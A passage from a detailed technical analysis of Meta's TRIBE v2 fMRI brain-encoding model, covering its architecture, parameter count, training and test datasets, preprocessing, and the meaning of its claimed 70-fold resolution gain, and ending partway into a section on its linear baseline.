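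D'Ascoli and colleagues use modality dropout to prepare the model for silent films and podcasts, and to stop it from relying too heavily on one modality. In each training example, they zero out each modality with a probability of 0.3, and draw again if this would remove all three.

These probabilities determine how much practice the model gets with each combination. For film windows that start with all three modalities, the chances are:

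| Modalities that remain | Share of training examples |
| --- | --- |
| Text, audio and video | 35.3% |
| Audio and text only, as in a podcast | 15.1% |
| Video only, as in a silent film | 6.5% |
| Any other combination | 43.2% |

The paper says the zeros replace a modality's input, but in *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, the code of a modified version of TRIBE v2 called CortexLab, they replace the 384 numbers after the projection. The port fills a missing modality with zeros at the same point, so a modality the user never supplied would look the same as one blanked during training. CortexLab's code has no second draw, so it would blank all three modalities in 2.7% of cases, but Meta's own code may differ.

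Dropout changes the input but not the scan that the model has to predict. If dropout blanks the video of a *Friends* scene, the target is still the brain activity of someone who watched the scene. The model can reduce its error by guessing the visual response from the soundtrack, for example by predicting activity in face areas when people are talking. The same guess would be wrong for a podcast, where there is nothing to see.

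The training data partly corrects this, because eight of the 25 people listened to spoken stories without any picture. But the video third is filled with zeros both for a spoken story and for a film whose picture is missing, so the model can only distinguish them by the sound and the words. A predicted response in visual areas to a podcast could therefore reflect what listeners' brains do, or what usually appears on screen when people talk like that. d'Ascoli and colleagues do not separate these two explanations. Comparing the predictions for a film's soundtrack with scans of people who only heard it could help do so.

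### One output layer per person

The transformer and everything before it are shared by all 25 people in training. The subject block, which comes last, has a separate linear layer for each person. If $u_k(t)$ is number $k$ in the shared list at time $t$, the prediction for person $s$ at vertex $v$ is

$$\hat y_{s,v}(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{D}W_{s,k,v}\,u_k(t)+b_{s,v}$$

The weights form a tensor, a three-dimensional table, of size people × latent size × brain locations. With the paper's latent size of $D=1{,}152$, this is 25 × 1,152 × 20,484. Choosing a person selects one slice of the tensor.

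The shared part of the model learns from everyone's scans how to describe a stimulus in a way that helps predict brain activity. Each person's layer learns how to use that description to predict activity at each location in that person's brain. If one person's face-responsive patch lies a few millimetres further forward than another's, the two people's layers can use the same "face" numbers to predict activity at different vertices.

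Differences in timing are harder to capture, because the output layer for second 30 uses only the list for second 30. If a person's blood response is slow, their output layer can give more weight to information about slightly earlier moments, but only if the transformer has already put that information in the list, which is the same for everyone.

In the paper, the model also adds a learned "subject embedding" at the start of the transformer, so that the shared layers' output can vary by person. The released configuration switches this off, so the transformer performs the same computation for everyone and only the final linear layer can account for individual differences. This makes the model less flexible but simplifies predictions for new people, who have no learned subject embedding and would otherwise need a substitute.

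### The layer for unseen people

There is no slice to choose for someone who took no part in training, so d'Ascoli and colleagues add one extra output layer. In 10% of training examples, chosen at random, the model uses this layer instead of the person's own. Meta's *neuraltrain.models.common.SubjectLayers*, the documentation of this component, describes the step as replacing a person's number with that of a shared "dropout subject". The code quoted in *tribev2 0.0.2*, an older version of the port, reserves space for 26 layers when there are 25 people.

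The extra layer learns a typical response because training minimises squared error. Suppose three people watch the same scene, and their signals at one vertex are +1.2, +0.6 and −0.3. The layer has no input identifying the person, so it must make the same prediction for all three. The prediction with the smallest total squared error is the mean, +0.5. The same holds at every vertex and every moment.

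None of the three people had a signal of +0.5. Averages can also differ from individuals more systematically. If a small patch of cortex responds strongly in everyone but in slightly different places, the average shows a wider and weaker patch. If half the people respond with +1 and the other half with −1, the average is 0, although no one's response was 0.

The software calls this the "average subject". In the code quoted by *tribev2 0.0.2*, the average mode uses the extra layer, which has its own weights, rather than an average of the 25 personal layers taken after training. In each pass through the data, the extra layer receives a tenth of the examples, drawn from all 25 people, and the selection changes each time. Over 15 passes, a given example has a $1-0.9^{15}$, or 79%, chance of reaching the layer at least once.

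The "typical" response also depends on the stimulus. The layer receives no information about who is in the scanner, but the type of stimulus narrows down the possibilities, because in training only four people watched films with dialogue, eight listened to stories, ten watched short clips with sound and three watched silent video. The lowest error comes from predicting the mean response of the eight listeners for a podcast, and of the three viewers for a silent film. The shared transformer reduces this effect because it learns from everyone, but the typical response to a silent film may still be based largely on three people.

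Brain Encoding Response Generator notes that the released model always uses the unseen-subject layer, so users cannot select a particular person. The download's size confirms that it does not include the 25 personal layers.

### Counting the parameters

Neither the paper nor the configuration file gives the number of parameters (the values set during training), so the following count is calculated from the layer sizes. It covers only the trained part, which excludes Llama, Wav2Vec-BERT and V-JEPA 2.

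| Part | Calculation | Parameters (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projections to 384 numbers | (6,144 + 2,048 + 2,816) × 384 | 4.2 |
| Learned positions | 1,024 × 1,152 | 1.2 |
| Attention | 8 layers × 4 × 1,152 × 1,152 | 42.5 |
| Feed-forward networks | 8 layers × 2 × 1,152 × 4,608 | 84.9 |
| Extra linear layer | 1,152 × 2,048 | 2.4 |
| Output layer | 2,048 × 20,484 | 42.0 |
| Total, with small terms | | 177.2 |

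The small terms are the constants that some layers add and about 18,000 scaling factors in the transformer. Attention and the feed-forward networks make up the transformer's 127 million parameters, or 72% of the total.

At four bytes each, 177.2 million parameters take up about 708.8 million bytes. Meta's checkpoint is 708,856,138 bytes. The port's copy, uploaded in *Add model card, safetensors weights, config, build_args and fsaverage5 mesh*, is 708,832,652 bytes, about 11,000 more than the calculated size. That is as close as one could expect, since a file needs a little extra space to list its contents.

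The match fits two groups of layers per extractor, not the three that *tribev2-rs* lists, because a third would add 8.5 million bytes. It also leaves no room for the paper's 8,802 deeper voxels, which would add 72 million bytes to the output layer. The checkpoint predicts activity only in the cortex, so it can't provide predictions for the hippocampus or the amygdala.

With all the output layers from training, the model would have 1.23 billion parameters and take up about 4.9 gigabytes, seven times the size of the download. The 25 personal layers and the unseen-subject layer would account for 26 × 42 million = 1.09 billion of those parameters, or almost nine tenths.

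This growth becomes a problem when fine-tuning on new people. The largest test dataset has 321 participants, whose output layers would need 13 billion parameters at the released model's size. d'Ascoli and colleagues therefore split the output layer into a shared part and a smaller personal part. The shared part passes 128 numbers to the personal part, so each person needs 128 × 20,484 weights, or 2.6 million.

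The released model has an extra linear layer that the paper doesn't mention. It expands the transformer's 1,152 numbers to 2,048 just before the output layer. The configuration calls it a "low-rank head", a term for a layer that reduces the number of parameters by compressing the data to fewer numbers. Because this one expands the data instead, the output layer needs 42 million weights per person, compared with 23.6 million if it took the 1,152 numbers directly.

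The wider layer also doesn't let the finished model do anything that a direct layer couldn't. The two linear layers have no nonlinear function between them, so multiplying their matrices together would give a single layer with the same predictions, apart from rounding, and make the download about 83 megabytes smaller. The extra layer may have made training easier, since two linear layers in a row can learn differently from one, but the paper contains no test of this.

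The trained part is small next to the frozen networks, which have more than four billion parameters. It is also fast, taking 17 milliseconds to process 100 input steps on the graphics processor of an Apple M4 Pro, according to *tribev2-rs*. When a user runs the model on a new film, computing the embeddings takes nearly all the time.

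## Whose brain scans was it trained on, and how?

The released TRIBE v2 has 177 million parameters, trained on brain scans of 25 people who together spent 451.6 hours in a scanner. Many descriptions give much larger numbers because they include another 695 people, whose scans d'Ascoli and colleagues collected for testing.

| | People | Hours of scans | Hours per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
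| Training | 25 | 451.6 | 18.1 |
| Testing | 695 | 666.1 | 1.0 |
| Total | 720 | 1,117.7 | 1.6 |

The number of people whose scans were used in training rose from 4 in version 1 to 25 in version 2. Meta's announcement makes it easy to think the number rose to more than 700, because it describes version 1 as trained on four individuals and then introduces version 2 with the words "we leverage a massive dataset of more than 700 healthy volunteers". The paper's abstract has a similar sentence about 720 people. Neither the announcement nor the abstract mentions the 25.

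Press reports then wrongly described the total as training data. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts* says the model was trained on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people, and heise online's *Meta FAIR* gives over 700 people and 1,115 hours of training material. Brain Encoding Response Generator lists 25 people under "training data" and 720 under "performance" on the same page.

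In a separate experiment, d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned the model on part of the test participants' scans. The released weights do not come from that experiment, since their configuration file lists only the 25 people and the four training datasets.

### The training datasets

The four training datasets are Courtois NeuroMod, LeBel 2023, BoldMoments and Wen 2017. Other research groups recorded all four on 3-tesla scanners.

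| Dataset and location | People | Hours of scans | What they watched or heard | Seconds between images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Courtois NeuroMod, Montreal | 4 | 268.7 | Six seasons of *Friends* and four films | 1.49 |
| LeBel 2023, Austin | 8 | 85.8 | 27 spoken stories, plus 57 more for three people | 2 |
| BoldMoments, MIT | 10 | 61.9 | 1,102 silent three-second clips | 1.75 |
| Wen 2017, Purdue University | 3 | 35.2 | 972 silent clips joined into eight-minute segments | 2 |

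Courtois NeuroMod supplies 60% of the hours. The project scanned six people, but only four people's data were public. For each of the four, TRIBE v2 uses 55 hours of *Friends* and 10 hours of films, as described in *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025). The participants watched two of the films, *Hidden Figures* and the BBC nature documentary *Life*, twice.

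LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*, played eight people autobiographical stories, mostly from the podcast *The Moth*. Each story has a single speaker, so the model's only training examples of conversation come from *Friends* and the films. Five of the listeners heard about six hours of stories, and the other three heard nearly 17. Those three and the four people in Montreal account for roughly 70% of all the training hours.

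The other two datasets have no sound. Wen, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Encoding and Decoding with Deep Learning for Dynamic Natural Vision*, asked three women to keep their eyes on a central cross while clips of people, animals and landscapes played around it. They showed 2.4 hours of film twice and another 40 minutes ten times. Lahner, Dwivedi and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling short visual events through the BOLD moments video fMRI dataset*, also had people look at a central cross. They showed 1,000 clips three times and the other 102 ten times. Each clip lasted three seconds and was followed by a one-second gap. A quarter of the trials had no clip, so almost half of the 61.9 hours of scans were recorded with no video playing.

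d'Ascoli and colleagues describe the BoldMoments clips as videos with sound but without speech, and count 32.2 hours of audio for them. This is a mistake about what the participants experienced. Lahner and colleagues played the clips silently, as Xu also notes, so 13 of the 25 people in training watched video without sound, not three.

The original clips have soundtracks, and the released configuration extracts audio from video without an exception for this dataset. The model therefore probably received sounds that participants never heard. For a clip of a barking dog, it would get the embedding of a bark and learn to predict activity in the auditory cortex of someone who heard only the scanner. This could weaken its predictions for sounds in short clips. Its predictions for films are less likely to suffer, because a stream of three-second clips with gaps differs enough from a film for the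 transformer to treat the two separately.

The paper's total of 100.7 hours of training video is too high because it counts each BoldMoments clip again every time a person watched it. The 1,102 clips last only 55 minutes altogether. Without the repeats, the model trained on about 68 hours of video, 94% of it from *Friends* and the four films.

### The test datasets

The test datasets have the opposite design, with many people who each spent a short time in the scanner.

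| Dataset | People | Hours of scans | What they watched or heard | Scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database (NNDb) | 86 | 160.6 | One of ten full-length films | 3 tesla |
| Le Petit Prince | 112 | 180.2 | *The Little Prince*, read aloud | 3 tesla |
| Narratives | 321 | 146.6 | Spoken stories | 3 tesla |
| Human Connectome Project | 176 | 178.7 | About an hour of film clips | 7 tesla |

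Le Petit Prince is multilingual, so it also tests the model on languages other than English, the language of its training material. Nastase, Liu and colleagues published Narratives in *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension* (2021). It has the most participants, but only 27 minutes of scans per person on average. The Human Connectome Project has the clearest signal because it used a stronger magnet.

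The paper has two small errors about this last dataset. Its text gives 167 participants, but its table gives 176. The table is probably right, because the text elsewhere gives a total of 262 people for the two film datasets, and subtracting the 86 from NNDb leaves 176. The text also describes the stimulus as "a full movie". According to Xu, participants watched four compilations of one- to four-minute clips, with 20-second breaks, so the dataset can't test how brains respond to a two-hour plot.

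### Many hours from few people

d'Ascoli and colleagues give two reasons for not training on the larger group. Earlier work on language found that encoding models do better with a lot of data from each person. Measuring a reliable group response also requires many people, so the large datasets are more valuable for testing.

The variety of the material supports their choice. The 452 hours of training scans cover about 85 hours of different films and stories, while the 666 hours of test scans cover only about 30. The model needs new scenes, voices and sentences to learn how responses depend on the stimulus. Another episode provides these, whereas another person watching the same film adds another noisy recording of the response to the same scenes.

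Short recordings would also be poorly suited to fitting the personal output layers. In the released model, each of these layers has 2,048 weights per vertex, but the average Narratives participant would supply only about 1,600 seconds of scans to fit them. Each person in the Courtois data supplies about 240,000 seconds.

However, 25 people are a small sample for learning how a typical brain responds, and for films with dialogue there are only four. The paper doesn't include a version trained on the 695 people or on both groups, so it doesn't show how much training on only the 25 affects accuracy.

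### Preparing the scans

D'Ascoli and colleagues would have preferred to process the raw scans from all eight datasets with fMRIPrep, a standard program that corrects for head movement and aligns brain scans, but missing information and inconsistent file organisation made this impractical. They ran it only on the LeBel data. For the other seven, they started from scans that the original researchers had already aligned to one of three standard brain templates.

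The software then maps the signal from the scanned volume onto a mesh of the cortical surface. For each vertex of the mesh, it finds the point halfway between the outer and inner boundaries of the cortex and averages the signal within 3 mm of that point. The cortex is usually only 2 to 4 mm thick, so this 6 mm wide ball can include some of the white matter below or the other side of a fold.

This step uses the template's surface rather than each participant's own. This treats all the datasets alike, but it aligns people's folds less precisely than individual surfaces would. LeBel and colleagues had published hand-corrected surfaces for their eight listeners, and Wen and colleagues had matched their participants by folding pattern and tissue composition. The personal output layers can compensate for some of the misalignment, but the unseen-subject layer can't.

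The researchers then rescale the signal at each vertex, remove slow drift and interpolate to one value per second. The LeBel and Wen data have a brain image only every two seconds, so half of their values are averages of the two neighbouring ones.

### How drift can inflate a score

The drift that the transformer could exploit is strongest in the Wen and LeBel data.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a vertex doesn't respond to the film at all. Its signal consists of random noise with a variance of 1, plus a drift that climbs steadily from −1 to +1 during the recording. A ramp of this size has a variance of 1/3. A model that predicts the ramp and nothing else gets

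$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1/3}{1+1/3}}=0.5$$

Version 1 had an average encoding score of 0.31, so by comparison the vertex would look like one of the best-predicted places in the brain, even though its signal is unrelated to the film.

The model has to infer the drift from the stimulus alone. d'Ascoli and colleagues don't explain how the model's long window makes this possible, but if the signal tends to climb during recordings, the transformer can learn to predict a slight climb across every 100-second window. The stimulus can also indicate how much of the recording has passed. For example, if a story starts after ten seconds of silence and there are no earlier words for Llama to process, the recording must have just begun.

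An encoding model that covers only a few seconds at a time has less opportunity to fit the drift, so leaving the drift in would probably have exaggerated both the transformer's absolute score and its advantage over simpler models.

Detrending subtracts the drift before training so that the model doesn't learn to predict it. The released configuration switches detrending on but uses no high-pass filter, a stronger method that removes all slow changes. In common fMRI software, this setting subtracts a straight line from each recording. A drift that rises in the first half and falls in the second has no overall slope, so subtracting a straight line would leave it in place. Some drift may therefore remain in the data used for TRIBE v2, though d'Ascoli and colleagues report no test for it. LeBel and colleagues used a stricter method for their own processed version of the scans, subtracting a curve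 fitted over a moving 120-second window.

### The loss

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the mean squared error between the predicted and measured signals. For a 100-second window from person $s$, the error is

$$L=\frac{1}{100\times 20{,}484}\sum_{t=1}^{100}\;\sum_{v=1}^{20{,}484}\big(\hat y_{s,v}(t)-y_{s,v}(t)\big)^2$$

where $y_{s,v}(t)$ is the measured signal at vertex $v$ and $\hat y_{s,v}(t)$ is the prediction. All vertices have the same weight, including those that barely respond to films or stories.

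The loss is a squared error while the encoding score is a correlation, but the two are closely related. Suppose the measured signal at a vertex has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the prediction also has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of $a$ and a correlation of $r$ with the measured signal, the mean squared error is

$$1-2ar+a^2$$

The error is lowest at $a=r$, where it equals $1-r^2$. At a vertex with a correlation of 0.3, the lowest possible error is 0.91, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts zero. Most of the error remains even with a useful model, because most of the variation in a single scan is noise or activity unrelated to the stimulus.

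The result $a=r$ also means that good predictions vary less than real scans. At that same vertex, the predicted signal should have a standard deviation of about 0.3. Small predicted swings may mean only that the brain's response is hard to predict, not that it is weak.

### The training run

The 451.6 hours make about 16,000 windows, and the researchers train on roughly nine tenths of them. They process 16 windows at a time, and after each batch an optimiser changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. One pass through the training data takes about 900 batches.

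The learning rate controls the size of the steps. It rises in a straight line to 0.0001 over the first tenth of training, which avoids large changes while the parameters are still close to their random starting values. Then it falls along a cosine curve:

$$\eta(p)=10^{-4}\times\frac{1+\cos(\pi p)}{2}$$

Here $p$ runs from 0, when the learning rate peaks, to 1 at the end of training. The rate falls to half its maximum at $p = 0.5$ and to zero at $p = 1$, so the last steps make only small adjustments.

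After each pass, the researchers measure the correlation on held-out data. They stop when it has not improved for three passes, because further training would mostly fit noise. The whole run takes a day on one graphics processor.

The settings released with the weights differ from this recipe:

| | Paper | Released configuration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Windows per batch | 16 | 8 |
| Optimiser | AdamW | Adam, without weight decay |
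| Early stopping | After three passes without improvement | Off |
| Maximum number of passes | 15 | 15 |

The clearest difference is the batch size. Halving the number of windows per batch doubles the number of steps per pass, but each step uses a noisier estimate of how to change the weights. The optimisers, Adam and AdamW, differ only in that AdamW handles weight decay (a slight shrinking of the weights at every step) separately. Without weight decay they are the same, and the paper mentions no regularisation beyond the loss. With early stopping off, the released run could continue for all 15 passes, after which the software kept the version with the best validation score.

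None of this makes the released weights suspect, but anyone reproducing them should follow the configuration file. The paper doesn't report how much these settings affect accuracy.

### Held-out stimuli

The held-out data are films, stories and clips that do not appear in the training set. Where the original researchers had defined a split, d'Ascoli and colleagues use it; otherwise they hold out a random 10% of the material. Splitting by stimulus matters because several people watched the same things. If one person's scan of a *Friends* episode were in the training set and another person's were in the validation set, the model could do well by memorising the typical response to that episode.

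This validation tests the model on new material, but with people whose scans it was trained on. Xu's comparison measures something different, because the people are new but the material is mostly familiar. The four test datasets are the hardest case because both the people and the material are new.

An unseen episode of *Friends* is still close to the training material, since it has the same actors, apartment and laughter as the hundred or so episodes in the training set. Gifford and colleagues measured how much this similarity can matter with a simple linear model trained on the same series and films. Its average correlation was 0.20 on the next season of *Friends* but only 0.09 on films chosen to be unlike the training material. Some of that gap may arise because those films are harder for any model to predict, but a good score on held-out episodes doesn't guarantee a similar score on other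 material.

The researchers use the validation set both to choose which of up to 15 versions of the model to keep and to calculate the encoding scores for the 25 people. This makes the scores too high, but probably only slightly, with this much data and so few versions. The bias doesn't affect results on the four test datasets.

### Who is missing

The 25 people in the training data were all healthy adults who volunteered at universities or research centres in the United States or Canada. LeBel's participants were 21 to 34 years old, Wen's were 22 to 25, and Lahner's had an average age of 27. Their hearing or vision was normal or corrected to normal, so the data doesn't show how a deaf or blind person's brain responds. The films and stories are almost entirely in English and mostly American.

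The 695 test participants don't fill these gaps. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* gives ages for two groups from Narratives, one of 18 people aged 18 to 27 and one of 45 people aged 18 to 53 (average 23). Any errors in the model's predictions for seven-year-olds or people with dementia would not show up in these tests.

d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and name brain development, disease and the diversity of the world's population as goals for future work. Meta's announcement is more ambitious, presenting the release as a way to speed up breakthroughs in treating neurological disorders. The model has no data on how any such disorder changes the brain's response, so its predictions can at most provide a healthy baseline for comparison, and one based mainly on young North American adults.

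## What does the 70-fold gain in resolution measure?

In its announcement, Meta says TRIBE v2 has "a 70x resolution increase as compared to similar models", but it doesn't name these models or define resolution. The released model predicts activity at 20,484 places in the brain. This conflicts with the most common explanation of the 70-fold figure, that TRIBE v2 predicts activity at 70,000 places and TRIBE v1 at 1,000.

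The explanation developed in press coverage. The Decoder reported that the new model predicts 70,000 voxels and its predecessor 1,000, and heise online presented the 70-fold figure as a comparison with TRIBE v1. Neuroscience News' *Meta's TRIBE AI* added the word "spatial", describing a gain in spatial resolution over previous systems. A newsletter, *Meta Open-Sources TRIBE v2*, gave the 70,000 voxels as the reason for the 70-fold gain.

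The figure of 70,000 places does not appear in Meta's announcement, the instructions for the model or the May text of the paper. D'Ascoli and colleagues promise "high-resolution brain responses" in the abstract they published on the day of the release, but they give no number. The 70,000 may come from an earlier version of the paper, but it does not describe the released model. When Meta first uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the configuration file already specified the fsaverage5 mesh and its 20,484 vertices.

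### Counting the places

| | Places | Compared with 1,000 parcels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press reports | 70,000 | 70 times |
| Paper, cortex and deeper structures | 29,286 | 29 times |
| Released model, cortex only | 20,484 | 20 times |

The paper's total adds together 20,484 cortical vertices and 8,802 deeper voxels, but no single network seems to predict all of them. d'Ascoli and colleagues describe the targets as either the vertices or the voxels, and Meta's code has a separate training script for each. The release doesn't include the weights for the deeper voxels. An outside developer has trained a substitute on the BoldMoments data, and Fernandez's *TRIBE v2 Subcortical Head (Lahner)* reports a correlation of 0.165 on held-out data.

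Even counting the faster output, the gain is less than 70-fold. TRIBE v1 produced a map every 1.49 seconds and version 2 produces one every second, so the released model outputs about 31 times as many numbers per second of film, or about 44 times as many if the deeper voxels are included. A 70-fold increase in the number of brain locations would require a comparison model with about 290 outputs, or about 420 if the deeper voxels count.

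The Decoder's "1,000 voxels" for version 1 is also a mistake. Version 1 predicted responses in 1,000 parcels, which together cover the whole cortex at a coarse resolution. A typical scan has about 100,000 voxels, so a model of 1,000 voxels would cover about 1% of it and could hardly offer the "whole-brain" prediction in the title of d'Ascoli and colleagues' 2025 paper.

### Spacing

Resolution usually means the smallest distance at which two things can be told apart. On a surface, this distance shrinks only with the square root of the number of points. Twenty times as many points are about 4.5 times closer together, and 70 times as many would be about 8.4 times closer.

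Each hemisphere has roughly 100,000 square millimetres of cortex, so an average parcel in version 1 covers about 200 square millimetres and is some 14 mm across. Version 2 has 10,242 vertices per hemisphere, according to Brain Encoding Response Generator. That is one for every 10 square millimetres, so neighbouring vertices are 3 to 4 mm apart.

This is a real improvement because version 1 could only predict the average response of each parcel, and a parcel 14 mm across may contain both a patch that responds to faces and tissue that does not. Users of version 2 can also group the vertices by any brain atlas. Version 1's predictions can't be regrouped this way because they give only one value per parcel.

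A finer grid shows finer detail only if the measurements contain it. Copying each of version 1's 1,000 values to the roughly 20 vertices inside its parcel would produce a map with 20,484 numbers but no new information. Projecting the training scans onto the full fsaverage mesh, which has 327,684 vertices, would raise the nominal gain to 328-fold without any new measurements.

### Neighbouring points share a signal

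The signal at each vertex is an average over a ball with a radius of 3 mm. Two balls of radius $r$ whose centres are a distance $d$ apart share this fraction of their volume:

$$1-\frac{3d}{4r}+\frac{d^3}{16r^3}$$

For $r=3$ mm, the overlap is 15% at a spacing of 4 mm and 31% at 3 mm. Neighbouring vertices would therefore have similar signals even if the signal in each cubic millimetre of brain varied independently.

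The 70-fold gain in resolution doesn't provide 70 times as much detail about brain activity, because neighbouring patches of cortex often do similar work and the blood supply spreads the response beyond the active neurons. The scanner also averages the signal within each voxel, and aligning the scans with a standard template blurs it further. The 2 mm grid for the deeper structures has the same limitation. Converting a scan from 3 mm to 2 mm cubes gives 3.4 times as many voxels, but the extra values are only interpolated.

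The released model's unseen-subject layer also blurs its predictions, because it averages over people whose active patches lie in slightly different places. Spacing the vertices more closely can't remove this blur.

### At most 1,152 patterns

The network's structure sets a separate limit. The transformer produces 1,152 numbers for each time step, and the code in *tribev2 0.0.2* applies only linear steps to them. Meta's documentation likewise describes the output layers as "per-subject linear projections". Every predicted map therefore has the form

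$$\hat y(t)=b+\sum_{k=1}^{1152}u_k(t)\,m_k$$

Here $b$ and the 1,152 maps $m_k$ are the same for every film, and each has 20,484 values. The film affects only the weights $u_k(t)$, which determine how much each map contributes. Because the expansion to 2,048 numbers is linear, it adds no patterns.

The predicted values at 1,152 suitably chosen vertices are enough to calculate the other 19,332 without running the model again. Users can check this with a principal component analysis, which finds the independent patterns in a set of data. An hour of film gives 3,600 maps, and the analysis should find no more than 1,152 patterns in them, apart from rounding errors.

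Version 1 had 1,000 outputs, so its maps could vary in at most 1,000 independent ways. Version 2 builds its maps from 1,152 patterns, which raises that limit by only 15%. This comparison understates the improvement, because the patterns can vary inside what used to be a single parcel. They can also be sharp, since one of them could in principle be zero everywhere except at a single vertex. It is unclear whether the limit reduces accuracy much, because neighbouring vertices share so much signal that real brain maps may need fewer patterns.

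The limit is much tighter in the fine-tuning experiment. Each person's output layer receives only 128 numbers, so each fine-tuned map has a value at all 20,484 vertices but is a mixture of at most 128 patterns. Version 1's 1,000 parcels allowed far more patterns.

### Testing for fine detail

The best test of effective resolution is whether the model predicts patterns that a coarser map could not show. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, looked for two such patterns in the released model. The first is the map of the visual field in the early visual areas, and the second is the gradual change in preferred pitch across the primary auditory cortex.

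Strawa gave the model videos of a rotating checkerboard wedge and expanding rings, and recordings of tones that rose and fell over five octaves. He then worked out each vertex's preferred position or pitch from the predictions, as researchers do with real scans. To check that this analysis could find maps of these preferences, he first ran it on an artificial stand-in with known maps built in. The angles it recovered for the visual map had a correlation of 0.997 with the true ones.

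For TRIBE v2 the same correlation was −0.02. The model didn't even distinguish left from right, although in a real brain each hemisphere's early visual areas respond to the opposite side of the field of view. The auditory vertices all preferred nearly the same pitch, so having thousands of separate outputs didn't help. The middle half of their preferred pitches fell within 0.14 octaves, compared with 2 octaves in the stand-in.

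The mesh did not cause the failures, since the stand-in's maps fit on it. The visual failure was predictable because of patch averaging, but the auditory failure is harder to explain. Strawa suggests that the training material, mostly speech and film sound, may have contributed.

The model did much better with motion. Strawa compared its responses to moving and stationary dots and selected the 1% of vertices with the largest difference. Of these, 22% lay in MT+, a motion-sensitive area that makes up 0.42% of the cortex. The share fell to 11% when he removed the silent audio track from the videos, still about 25 times the share expected by chance. The model can therefore place a response in a small area, but this is not strong evidence that the finer grid helps. MT+ has about 86 vertices on this mesh, roughly the size of four of version 1's parcels, so a map with 1,000 parcels might have located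 it too.

d'Ascoli and colleagues' own comparison with laboratory experiments doesn't test fine detail numerically. They show the predicted and measured maps at full resolution, but to calculate the agreement they average the values within 360 parcels, each with about 57 vertices. That is coarser than the output of version 1.

### Parcel scores and vertex scores

The change of grid also makes the accuracy of the two versions hard to compare, because averaging removes noise. Suppose that all $n$ vertices in a parcel contain the same response to the film, with variance $S$, plus noise with variance $N$. If the noise at any two vertices has a correlation of $\rho$, a perfect prediction of the response correlates with the parcel's average at

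$$r_n=\sqrt{\frac{S}{S+N\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)}}$$

If a response has a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 9 and $\rho=0.3$, the perfect prediction scores 0.32 at a single vertex and 0.50 for a parcel of 20 vertices. The model is equally good in both cases, and only the measurement noise differs. With independent noise, the parcel score would be 0.83.

Averaging can also hide a response. If half of a parcel responds to faces with +1 and the other half with −1, the average is zero and the parcel score is poor, although a good model could predict every vertex. When responses are similar across a parcel, the parcel score will usually be higher than the vertex scores. The paper does not include a fair comparison of the two versions, which would average version 2's predictions and the measured scans over version 1's parcels, remove drift from both versions' data and then calculate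 both scores on the same films.

The paper also leaves some doubt about whether it calculates scores per vertex or per parcel. The methods section defines the encoding score as an average over people and "parcels", although the model predicts responses at vertices. "Parcels" may be left over from the first paper, or the researchers may have averaged the signals within parcels before calculating the correlations, which would tend to raise the scores.

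### Which predecessor?

The size of the gain in resolution depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. The Algonauts competition supplied its scans as 1,000 parcels, so version 1's coarse grid reflects that format rather than the state of the art. Researchers who fit a separate regression for each voxel had for years been predicting responses at about 100,000 places per person, five times as many as the released TRIBE v2 does. d'Ascoli and colleagues themselves call a model of this kind the "current gold standard for voxel-wise encoding".

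Unlike those older models, TRIBE v2 combines a fairly fine grid with several modalities and predictions for new people. By "similar models", Meta may mean models built to do all three, but then the group is small and Meta should have named them.

The 70-fold gain does not improve resolution in time, which the slow blood response still limits. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot capture the millisecond dynamics of neurons. Two words spoken 300 milliseconds apart produce overlapping responses in the scan, and a finer mesh cannot separate them.

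## How accurate are the predictions, for known and for new people?

TRIBE v2 is most accurate in the parts of the brain that process what a person is watching or hearing. d'Ascoli and colleagues first tested it on the 25 people whose scans it had trained on, using films, clips and stories held out from training. The correlations between predicted and measured activity peaked in the temporal lobes, which process sound and speech, for spoken stories and in the visual cortex for video clips. They peaked in both areas for *Friends* and the four films, and predictions were better than chance across most of the cortex.

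With this much data, even weak predictions can be better than chance. fMRI measurements taken close together in time are not independent, so the researchers keep only one time point per minute. They then compare the correlation between predicted and measured signals with correlations between unrelated random signals. If a person's held-out recordings last six and a half hours, this leaves 390 time points, and correlations between unrelated signals have a standard deviation of about 0.05. A vertex with a correlation of 0.1 would roughly reach the usual 5% threshold, although the prediction would account for only 1% of the variance in its signal.

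Accuracy also depends on how alike people's responses are. In all three datasets that Xu used, regions where people responded similarly to the same film were easier to predict. Giving a linear model the person's recent brain activity as well as the film helped most in regions where responses differed more between people. On the Human Connectome Project clips, it raised the correlation by about 0.04 in the Control and Default networks (frontal and parietal areas involved in planning, memory and following a plot), but by only 0.02 in visual areas. TRIBE v2 doesn't receive recent brain activity, so it can't gain accuracy this way.

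### Deeper structures

Scores for structures below the cortex, such as the hippocampus and the amygdala, are a third to a half of those for the cortex, so the predictions for these structures account for a ninth to a quarter as much of the variance in the signal.

d'Ascoli and colleagues do not explain the gap, but measurement is probably part of it. Deep structures are further from the scanner's receiver coils, so their signal is weaker, and each heartbeat moves them slightly. The processing also gives the cortex an advantage. The signal at a cortical vertex is an average over a ball of about 113 cubic millimetres, while a deep voxel covers 8, so less of its noise cancels out. It is also possible that these structures simply respond less to films and stories.

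d'Ascoli and colleagues report that sound and text predict the signal even in parts of the lateral ventricles, which contain fluid, not neurons, and so serve as an unplanned control. This signal may spill over from neighbouring tissue, or it may come from breathing and heart rate, which can change with the story. The same effects could explain some of the low but significant scores in nearby structures.

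### The linear baseline

To find out how much the transformer adds, d'Ascoli and colleagues replaced it with a linear convolution and left the rest of the model in place. The baseline receives the same embeddings from the same three frozen networks. Its prediction for person $s$ is

$$\hat y_s(t)=W_s\sum_{d\in D}K_d\,P\,e(t-d)$$

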